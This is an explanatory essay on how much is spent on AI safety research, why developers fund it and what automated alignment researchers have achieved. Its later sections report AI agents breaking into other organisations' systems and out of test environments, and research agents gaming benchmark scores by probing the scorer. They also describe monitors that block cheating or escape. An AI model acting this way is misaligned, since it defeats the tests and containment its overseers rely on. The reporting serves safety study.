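Public funding adds to these figures. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, announced $20 million in grants for AI safety in 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, an international fund for independent research, and OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to it in February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). These amounts cover individual programmes rather than total spending. Adding the whole budget of every government institute would overstate the total, because institutes also test companies' models and advise ministers.

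The largest unknown is what frontier developers spend on their own safety teams and the computing power those teams use. Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI, writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety, but gives no amount in money, staff or computing time. OpenAI's $7.5 million is a gift to outside researchers, so it does not indicate how much the company spends on safety internally.

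A published budget would also be hard to interpret. Training a chatbot to follow instructions could count as safety research or as product development, and a company that wanted to look careful could count most of its model training as safety research. Staff numbers have the same problem, since one engineer may work on both a model's reliability and its speed. The most useful figure would be spending on research that the company would not need for its products, but calculating it would require judging each project.

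In the interview with Gilson, Jones put 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and called the right amount "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The $1.8 billion from grantmakers is about 0.6% of that $310 billion. Even if developers spent ten times as much as the grantmakers, the total would be roughly $20 billion, or just over 6%, which would not close the gap with Jones's estimate.

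Jones gives a more modest benchmark in his slides, where he calls spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion a year, straightforward to justify. A total of $20 billion would be a fifth of that.

Even if Anthropic spread its $895 billion of computing commitments evenly over ten years, it would pay about $90 billion a year, some 50 times what grantmakers expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The comparison shows that the industry can raise very large sums when it expects a return. But a data centre and a research project can have very different returns per dollar, so the comparison doesn't establish how much safety research is worth funding.

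### The return on the next dollar

A small budget can be the right one, because whether to spend more depends on what the next dollar would achieve. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 650,000.

Suppose the first billion dollars a year lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, because it pays for the best ideas and researchers, and a second billion lowers it by only 1 in 1 million. The first billion is then worth about $65 billion and the second about $650 million, so spending should stop somewhere between $1 billion and $2 billion. Even $2 billion is less than 1% of Jones's $310 billion. But nobody can reliably tell in advance whether the second billion would instead lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. If it did, it would be worth $6.5 billion, and stopping at $1 billion would be a serious mistake.

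Grantmakers' experience gives some indirect evidence that good projects remain unfunded. Coefficient Giving says that it keeps finding promising projects as it expands and still turns down good proposals to concentrate on the most important ones. If it reaches $1 billion, its commitments will have grown about sixfold in two years, which would be surprising if good projects had run out at the old level of funding. But grantmakers are judging their own choices, and they can't observe how much a grant lowers the risk of catastrophe. An organization that believes powerful AI may arrive within a few years also has reason to lower its standards and spend faster.

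According to Coefficient Giving, people are now scarcer than money. It says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main obstacle to doing more. It had earlier described itself as "acutely capacity-constrained" in a job advertisement for at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists about 110 full-time staff across all eleven funders, or one for every $16 million they expect to give in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has two full-time staff and expects to give $250 million.

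Funders have responded by making larger grants and reviewing them less. According to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also gave its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to a new alignment organization called Resolution. Faster decisions let the same staff grant more money, but they probably also let through more weak projects, which lowers the return on the next dollar.

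More money can relieve the shortage of researchers, but slowly. Organizations need time to hire and train people, which is why Coefficient Giving thinks a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. It encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries and buy more computing power. Higher salaries add to the supply of safety research when they draw engineers away from building more capable models, but add much less when they draw researchers away from other safety groups. If many groups bid for the same few hundred people, much of the new money will go to higher pay for work those people were already doing.

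## Why developers fund safety research anyway

Developers pay for safety research that brings them no obvious profit. This seems to contradict the fourth premise of the underprovision argument, that developers fund research only up to its private return. The premise is false if the return includes only sales, but true almost by definition if it also includes easier hiring, a good reputation, less trouble from regulators and acting on the founders' own convictions. With this broader return, the shortfall may be smaller than profits alone would suggest.

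These other motives reduce the shortfall only if they lead developers to fund work that lowers risk. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on either a monitoring system that nobody outside the company will see or twenty papers that job applicants will read. A developer that mainly wants to attract applicants will choose the papers, even if the monitoring system would prevent far more harm.

### Staff who care about safety

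An engineer who thinks her employer is reckless may want extra pay to stay, as workers in dangerous jobs do. If 100 engineers would each accept $200,000 a year less to work for a developer that takes safety seriously, a convincing safety programme saves the developer $20 million a year in wages. The programme saves more if it keeps people the developer could not quickly replace. Developers with this motive tend to spend on things employees can see, such as a safety team with its own budget and permission to publish. Safety researchers can judge the quality of that team's work, but applicants mostly know only what the company announces.

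In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), the best-known announcement of this kind, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike would lead a new team, which planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI also meant to share the results widely and help make other companies' models safe, so it was offering to supply a public good. The same announcement invited machine learning researchers to apply for jobs.

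The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by that July. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been 2.5% of the total three years later.

Even so, the team never got close to 20%, according to half a dozen people who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. One source said that nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. A later *New Yorker* investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. The team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left.

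OpenAI gained recruits and good publicity as soon as it announced the pledge. Most of the cost lay years ahead, and nobody outside the company could check whether it kept its promise. The team produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But Kahn's sources thought the team lost its only effective advocate when Sutskever fell out with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. (One said the shortage of chips had started earlier.) If they are right, the team's budget depended more on one founder's standing in the company than on a public promise.

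The resignations did not bring the team back. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by that August, including another co-founder, John Schulman. By 2026, Leike and two of the eight, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, were working at Anthropic. A developer with a better reputation for safety can evidently hire from its rivals, which gives it a reason to protect that reputation. As with business stealing, though, these moves add to the world's safety research only if the new employer gives researchers more computing power or more freedom than the old one did.

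Employees also matter because they can tell outsiders what happens inside a company. People who had seen OpenAI's budget told the public about the unkept pledge. They spoke anonymously, partly because OpenAI's exit agreements meant that anyone who criticised the company could lose their shares. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this clause and would change it. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to drop such agreements. The Hill reported that they described employees as "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

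### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing that progress if it became necessary. The full text is in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

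Support varied between companies. By the evening of July 28, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count quoted by thezvi that uses employee numbers from LinkedIn. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Some of the anonymous signers may have feared their employers, but others may have just wanted to avoid attention.

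The letter is poor evidence that staff can force a developer to spend money on safety, because an employer gives up very little by agreeing that the government should prepare for something. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers did not ask any company to slow down now. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

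It is better evidence for the underprovision argument itself. The signers wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The developers in the three-developer example reason the same way when they all wait. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI added that competition by default favours whoever will "move fastest and accept the most risk". Many of the people best placed to know therefore think their employers' good intentions won't be enough.

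Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, complained that the letter understated the danger. It did not mention extinction, and "emerging risks" could mean anything from a security breach to the end of humanity. Thezvi thinks the letter had to be this vague to get so many signatures. That seems likely, and if so, the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much the signers would give up for safety.

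### A reputation that rivals share

Trout argues that customers can judge a chatbot's everyday reliability fairly well because anyone can look up how often each chatbot invents facts. They have no similar information about rare and severe failures, so they may judge all developers by the worst accident any of them has had. After an accident at a single plant, Fukushima, in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for years. Trout notes that major accidents also contributed to successful movements against nuclear power in other countries, such as Germany and Switzerland.

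When customers react this way, the industry's reputation is a public good for developers, and each has too little reason to protect it. Suppose there are five equal developers, and one can spend $50 million to lower its own chance of a serious accident by 0.1 percentage points. The table shows three ways customers might react to an accident.

| Customers' reaction | Loss to the developer at fault | Effect on its four rivals together | What the precaution is worth to the developer | What it is worth to all five |
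|---|---|---|---|---|
| They trust every developer less | $20 billion | $80 billion loss | $20 million | $100 million |
| They stop using only that developer's AI and buy nothing instead | $100 billion | None | $100 million | $100 million |
| They leave that developer, mostly for its rivals | $100 billion | $80 billion gain | $100 million | $20 million |

In the first case, the developer will not pay for the precaution, although the industry would gain twice what it costs. In the third, the developer will pay, although this leaves the industry worse off. The public may well still be better off, since these figures exclude the losses of the accident's victims.

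Politicians seem to react as in the first row. After AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computer systems in the summer of 2026, the sponsors of several state AI laws called reports of the break-ins a warning shot. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) discusses "the AI labs" in general and their race to build more powerful systems. Investors reacted much less, if at all. Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own in July and still listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It might have been worth more without them, but the penalty can't have been severe.

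Looking for safety problems can also hurt a company's reputation. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that filters against help with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A developer that had checked less or published less would have had better press that week. Concern for reputation therefore gives developers reason to prevent failures that the public would hear about, but sometimes also gives them reason to keep failures from becoming public.

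### Staying ahead of regulators

By the time of the letter, the US government was already delaying AI products. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of a model after officials found it had similar capabilities. If a suspended model had been earning $400 million a week, three weeks off the market would have cost its developer $1.2 billion. Research that persuaded officials to leave the model on sale would have been worth that much to the developer, however little of the damage from a catastrophe the developer would bear.

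But developers have to know what would persuade officials. Nolan says the restrictions come with few rules and little transparency, which would make it hard to decide what research to fund. If officials name a test, developers will pay for it, but they will fund research beyond it only if they expect officials to ask for more later.

Companies also take on commitments before any law requires them, which can show lawmakers that a stricter law is unnecessary or give the company a say in drafting it. In July 2026 Anthropic listed its voluntary commitments on a public page and noted that the core requirements of the various frameworks overlap considerably. One piece of work can therefore satisfy several of them, which is efficient if the work is useful but also lets a company make more commitments with little extra work.

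Government pressure does not always favour caution. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the letter accused officials of pushing AI companies to give up their limits on military uses. Anthropic had rejected an arrangement that Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept. The signers thought that officials were relying on each company's fear that another would give in, and that this would work only if staff did not know where their counterparts stood. A public letter gives staff that information. It doesn't bind any employer, but it makes it easier to believe that the others will refuse. Developers need that confidence in the weakest-link case, where each will contribute only if it expects the rest to.

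### What founders believe

A founder who wants to prevent a catastrophe for its own sake doesn't need anyone else to see the work. Conviction is therefore the only one of these motives that could lead a developer to pay for a monitoring system nobody will ever see, or for a method whose whole benefit goes to the public. But even a founder with this conviction may stop funding such work when it becomes expensive.

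Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, tried to write his convictions into OpenAI's rules when he worked there. The "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter committed the company to stop competing with any rival that came close to safely building AI as capable as people, and to help it instead. In 2019, when Microsoft was about to invest, Amodei put this clause at the top of a list of safety demands. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft could block any such merger, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. By Amodei's account, Altman denied at the time that the blocking provision existed. Altman says he doesn't remember the exchange. The clause would have cost OpenAI nothing until it applied, when Microsoft stood to lose a great deal.

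Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, came to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

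Anthropic's leaders may have let competition override their convictions. Or they may still want to prevent a catastrophe but think that stopping alone would achieve little, because a less careful rival would carry on. Both explanations fit the decision, and a company has every reason to offer the second even when the first is true. In either case, any pressure from staff, customers and governments that February was not enough to make Anthropic keep its promise.

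The new policy also introduced public safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, preventing misuse, alignment and government policy, many of which the company says will need company-wide work. Such goals cost money from the start, while a promise to pause costs nothing until something triggers it. However, a company can make its goals easier to meet by keeping them modest.

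Beliefs also differ between founders. According to Tech Brew, Altman admitted to the *New Yorker* that he doesn't share much of the traditional outlook on AI safety, though he said OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". An argument that relies on founders' convictions has to hold for every developer that could cause a catastrophe, and the convictions of the least worried founder may matter most.

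### The pauses of 2026

That summer's incidents led both companies to stop some of their work. Altman said the breach involving OpenAI's agents had forced the company to pause model training, Axios reported. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, according to another Axios article, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a fuller account. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped using some riskier training tasks for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built a system that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to follow a list of precautions, which helps protect the whole industry's reputation.

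Staff, the public and government were all pressuring the companies at the time, so nobody can say which caused the pauses. Fear of another breach and the lawsuits that would follow might have been enough to cause them. The pauses also dealt mainly with the kind of failure that had just been in the news.

Anthropic's larger changes are more informative because they came before the incidents. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, because it was adding new ones faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks and put them back only after fixing them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. If each engineer cost $1 million a year and stayed for three months, the salaries came to about $38 million, or roughly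 four hours of revenue at the rate Anthropic reached in October. Delaying the features probably cost Anthropic more than the salaries did.

No public scandal forced these decisions, which is evidence that Anthropic acted from conviction. But it had business reasons too. Better security protects its models from theft, and a model that has learned to cheat is a worse product. Anthropic bears nearly the full cost of those problems, so a purely selfish company might have made the same decisions.

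Some of this work probably did lower risk. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks to see what careless training would do. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and none of the company's ordinary models behaved as badly. This is good evidence that training on flawed tasks is dangerous, though Anthropic ran the experiment itself. The experiment also does not show how much danger the April clean-up removed.

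The clean-up was also far from complete. Anthropic admits that it had paid too little attention to tests, especially those run by outside companies, and that its pre-release checks gave no warning of such severe misalignment. The first of its incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, until OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure prompted a search of Anthropic's records that the company's own convictions had not. The search began on July 23, two days after the disclosure, as the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic.

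Anthropic distinguishes a slowdown at one company from a slowdown across the industry, and says the second needs government and industry to act together. The events of 2026 fit that distinction. Developers accepted pauses of a few weeks on their own and asked for help with anything longer. Later in the year, Amodei announced a delay to a training run, but that too was measured in weeks (at least six).

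### When agents do the research

Automated researchers, AI agents that carry out research tasks, weaken some of these motives. If a developer spends $20 million a year to publish 40 safety papers at $500,000 each, a job applicant can reasonably infer that it takes the work fairly seriously. But if agents cut the cost of a paper to $5,000, a developer that cares nothing for safety can publish as many for $200,000. Applicants and journalists would then have to look for something still expensive, such as a postponed release or a large share of computing power devoted to safety.

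When agents do the research, a pledge of computing power like OpenAI's would be more informative than it was in 2023, provided that somebody could check it. Computing power was once used mainly for experiments, but it would then also run the researchers, so a team with 1% of the chips would have about 1% of the automated staff.

Regulators have a similar problem. Suppose a law requires a 200-page assessment of each new model. People writing it would have to spend weeks examining the model, and might find something. An agent could write a plausible assessment in an hour, so the requirement would no longer guarantee much work, and officials would need a check by someone they trust.

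Cheaper research makes developers more likely to fund safety work that protects the industry's reputation. In the first row of the table, the precaution cost $50 million and was worth $20 million to the developer. If AI agents cut the cost to $15 million, the developer would pay for it out of self-interest, even though four-fifths of the benefit would still go to its rivals. A founder with strong convictions could also buy more safety with the same money. But a founder without such convictions would need fewer people to agree, since agents don't resign as employees can.

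Employees' influence over a developer depends on how hard they are to replace. Suppose a safety researcher's work is worth $3 million a year and finding a successor takes six months. Her resignation would cost the company $1.5 million, so it should be willing to spend up to that much to keep her. If AI agents could take over immediately and do the work 90% as well, losing her would cost only $300,000 a year. Replacing staff with agents would also leave fewer people who could tell a reporter about a broken promise.

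Agents might instead make our researcher more important. One commentator thezvi quotes was shocked by how much agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. If she directs 50 agents whose work is worth $30 million a year, and only she can tell their good results from their bad ones, six months without her could cost $15 million, ten times as much as before. She would also decide what the agents worked on, and with so few people involved, a refusal from her would be hard to ignore. This is plausible as long as agents need expert supervision. Anthropic found that its automated alignment research covered only narrow failures and may have missed damage to abilities it did not measure, so somebody still has to judge the results.

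However, her influence comes from her judgment, not the number of agents she directs. If a colleague could get 95% as much out of the same agents, her departure would cost $1.5 million a year, about what it cost before she had any agents. Her employer also controls the computing power her agents run on. If it wanted less safety research, it would no longer have to dismiss anyone or wait for people to resign, because it could cut her from 50 agents to five in an afternoon. Similarly, OpenAI's leaders left the superalignment team its researchers but refused it the chips.

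## What automated safety research has achieved so far

Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, formerly of OpenAI's superalignment team, have helped build AI agents at Anthropic that do some kinds of alignment research on their own, much as that team had planned. So far, such agents do well when a computer can score the result and much worse when a person has to judge its quality.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

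Anthropic's first experiment took up a problem from the superalignment team's December 2023 paper. If people ever have to train AI systems smarter than themselves, those systems will be learning from a teacher that is often wrong. Researchers imitate this with two AI models. A weak model labels the training examples, making mistakes as it goes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

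$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model taught by the weak one} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model taught with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one could reach 80% with correct labels, a result of 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models being trained had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. Within five days they recovered 0.97 of the gap, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model use.

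The gains were smaller in other settings. Anthropic's own summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and that the second-best made coding worse. Wen and colleagues tried only one of the agents' methods in Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance, and they suspect that they applied the method badly.

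The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On the mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignored the teacher. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found. But the agents could use unlimited submissions to get feedback from the test, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the winning method performs.

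### Ten failures with ready-made tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a wider range of problems, made up of ten failures: deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), hallucination, concealing uncertainty, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), obeying instructions hidden in a document, and complying with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). Researchers had already published tests for many such failures.

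For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, and choose a training method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method before seeing how well it works.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, another AI model, which rejects any method that uses test questions or copies a stronger model's answers.
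4. Train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and post the result.

Each failure had three to five tests that counted toward the score. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{trained model's score} - \text{untrained model's score}}{1 - \text{untrained model's score}}$$

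A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the distance to a perfect score. The program combined the test results using a geometric mean, which is zero if there is no improvement on even one test. A method that closed 90% of the distance on two tests and none on a third would score zero, even though its ordinary average would be 60%. This made it hard for an agent to succeed by exploiting the quirks of one test.

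The methods worked fairly well outside the tests that the agents were optimizing for. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then tried one leading method for each failure on larger models. The method for deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large as the original, and the others worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The chosen methods also reduced nearly all the failures in longer conversations, in which one AI model invented situations to provoke bad behavior and graded the response.

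Working better than no training is a weak standard, though, and the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the distance to a perfect score on sycophancy when Chen and colleagues tested which of its parts mattered. The experiment also used small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and did not test whether the improvements would last through the extensive further training that developers often do.

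As a side effect, the model's scores for following instructions fell with all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single drop was statistically clear, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. The system rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but this check could miss a drop of about 11 points. A developer might not adopt a fix for deception that made its chatbot noticeably worse at doing what customers asked.

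A version of the study on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. According to the caption of its first figure, the agents improve safety scores "while preserving capability". The same caption in the paper reads "largely preserving", which fits the results better.

Another experiment was closer to how a developer might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. When trained on Sonnet's best dataset, which had about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a test of all ten failures. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. The agent's result is impressive for so little data, but it had been optimizing for that test, and Anthropic's training also had to address problems outside the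 ten.

### The agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and produced 30 ideas. For each of the seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to the model's other abilities.

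The comparison was uneven, as the authors acknowledge. The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Choosing the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points, the top scorer would look about 8 points better than it was. With more time and more at stake, researchers at frontier developers might also have done better. A person allowed 150 attempts might well have matched the agents, but would have needed far longer than two days.

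It is unclear how much human guidance adds on tasks like these. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction, and both groups did about equally well. But in the earlier experiment, giving each agent a different vague starting point helped a lot, because agents without one soon settled on similar ideas.

### What a result costs

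An hour of an agent's work cost Chen and colleagues about $4 in model use, less than 3% of what they paid a researcher for the same time. The difference in cost per finished result is much smaller, because agents make so many attempts.

| Result | Approximate cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues' best method | $18,000 | Model use and computing power for 800 agent-hours |
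| Two researchers tuning older methods for seven days | $16,800 | Eight-hour days at an assumed $150 an hour |
| Chen and colleagues' best method for one failure | Up to $960 | Model use by five agents for 48 hours |
| One researcher's idea for Chen and colleagues | Up to $1,200 | Eight hours at $150 an hour |

In the earlier experiment, the agents cost about as much as the two researchers would have at that rate, and produced a much better result. In the later one, the five agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. If all five ran for that long, the model use cost $128, about a tenth of the price of a researcher's eight hours. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes another 75 hours of chip time, which adds $300 if a chip rents for $4 an hour.

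These prices exclude the cost of the tests. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand for each test they considered. They needed several tests per failure, because agents that optimized for a single test did not find methods that worked beyond it. Most of the tests came from other people's published research, a spillover that made the agents' work much cheaper. For a failure that nobody has learned to measure, someone would first have to pay for research on how to measure it.

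### The same model on open questions

Claude Opus 4.8, the model that beat the 28 researchers, did badly when no test defined success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper, from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, examined the personas that chatbots adopt and how far people can control them. The other examined how to detect when a model's data has changed so much that its predictions may fail. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for chips to produce a paper worthy of the conference. The original authors then graded the result.

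Reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not fix.

The agents' judgment was much worse than their engineering. They started from reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors' early approaches, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the project on changing data, the agent tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 110 hours defending the claim that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

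AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a different approach. They both finished with more than half their money for model use unspent. The two rejected papers used roughly $1,000 and $1,230 of it, about as much as Chen and colleagues' agents could spend on a successful method. An attempt at open-ended research is therefore cheap too, but two attempts produced nothing publishable. (The agent working on personas did find one thing that interested the authors. Training a model on a misaligned style of speech alone did not make it misbehave more widely.)

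Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed all this and published their records. They also repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its $3,000 in just over two days and failed in much the same way.

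The agents' setup may explain part of the contrast with Chen and colleagues' results. Chen and colleagues' agents began each attempt afresh with written notes, while those in the NeurIPS projects worked for days on end and gradually stopped following instructions. Newer models may also do better. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

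### What developers report about themselves

Developers have much more experience with research agents than any outside experiment can provide, but they choose what to publish. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day a person worked. This figure measures how long the agents run, so it includes any time they spend repeating failed experiments.

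People still direct much of the work. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI does not separate safety research from capability research in any of these figures.

Anthropic published its own measure eleven days later, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines the levels. At level 3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without any human involvement. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at level 5.

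That percentage also combines safety and capability research, but Anthropic separately broke down its computing power for one week in July. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all AI research and 12% of the computing power for research carried out by AI, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If both figures are right, AI carried out twice as large a share of safety work as of the company's research overall. For example, if AI carried out 30% of all research, measured by computing power, it carried out 60% of safety research.

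It is unclear what the safety part contains. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls it "safety monitoring", which would suggest checking agents' behavior more than discovering new methods. However, Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, which lowers the safety share.

METR (2026), an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that their conclusion lacked adequate support. It criticized the sample size and questions of a survey about how people used the model, which was part of the evidence. The new measure draws on work records, which should be better evidence than people's impressions, but Anthropic still decides how to classify them.

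### Which safety research is easiest to automate

The evidence suggests a rough ranking, from the most readily automated kind of research to the least.

| Kind of research | What agents have done | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a well-specified failure | Beat researchers' untested ideas on seven failures | Tests of the failure |
| Engineering and experiments | Did all the engineering in two six-day projects | Choice of experiments, and help with longer tasks |
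| Open-ended research and theory | Produced minor findings and two rejected papers | The question, and a sense of when an approach has failed |
| Judging whether a whole system is safe | Supplied individual test results | The judgment |

Fixing a failure ranks first, even though it involves engineering, because an agent can use a reliable score to detect when something has gone wrong. In ordinary engineering, a person often has to do that. AI systems have also improved quickly at engineering. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems given a published paper's code and data could reproduce its results about 20% of the time in 2024 and had all but mastered that test fifteen months later. This could make it cheap to recheck published safety research.

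Theory's place in the ranking is the least certain, because both NeurIPS questions called for experiments. If a computer can check a proof, an agent gets the kind of feedback that worked well in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so proving a stated theorem may belong near the top. Deciding which theorem would make an AI system safer belongs much lower. Chen and colleagues contrast their ten failures with problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal everything it knows.

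Judging whether a whole system is safe comes last because it must also cover failures nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues' agents had nothing to optimize for in such cases. Some dangerous behavior may also appear only after days of work, so an agent could not make 150 attempts to fix it over a weekend.

Capability research may contain more easily scored work than alignment research. Anthropic writes that alignment research, unlike capability research, often involves "fuzzier" problems, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly because useful feedback is harder to get. Anthropic's July figures nonetheless suggest that AI was doing a larger share of safety work than of capability work, but they cover only one week at one company, and the safety work that agents took on may have been the easiest to score.

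## Whether cheaper research labor closes the gap

Research labor has become much cheaper for problems whose solutions a computer can score. A lower price leads developers to buy more safety research, but it also raises the amount worth buying for society as a whole, so the shortfall could shrink or grow. The outcome depends on how quickly additional research becomes less useful and on what else developers could do with the same AI agents.

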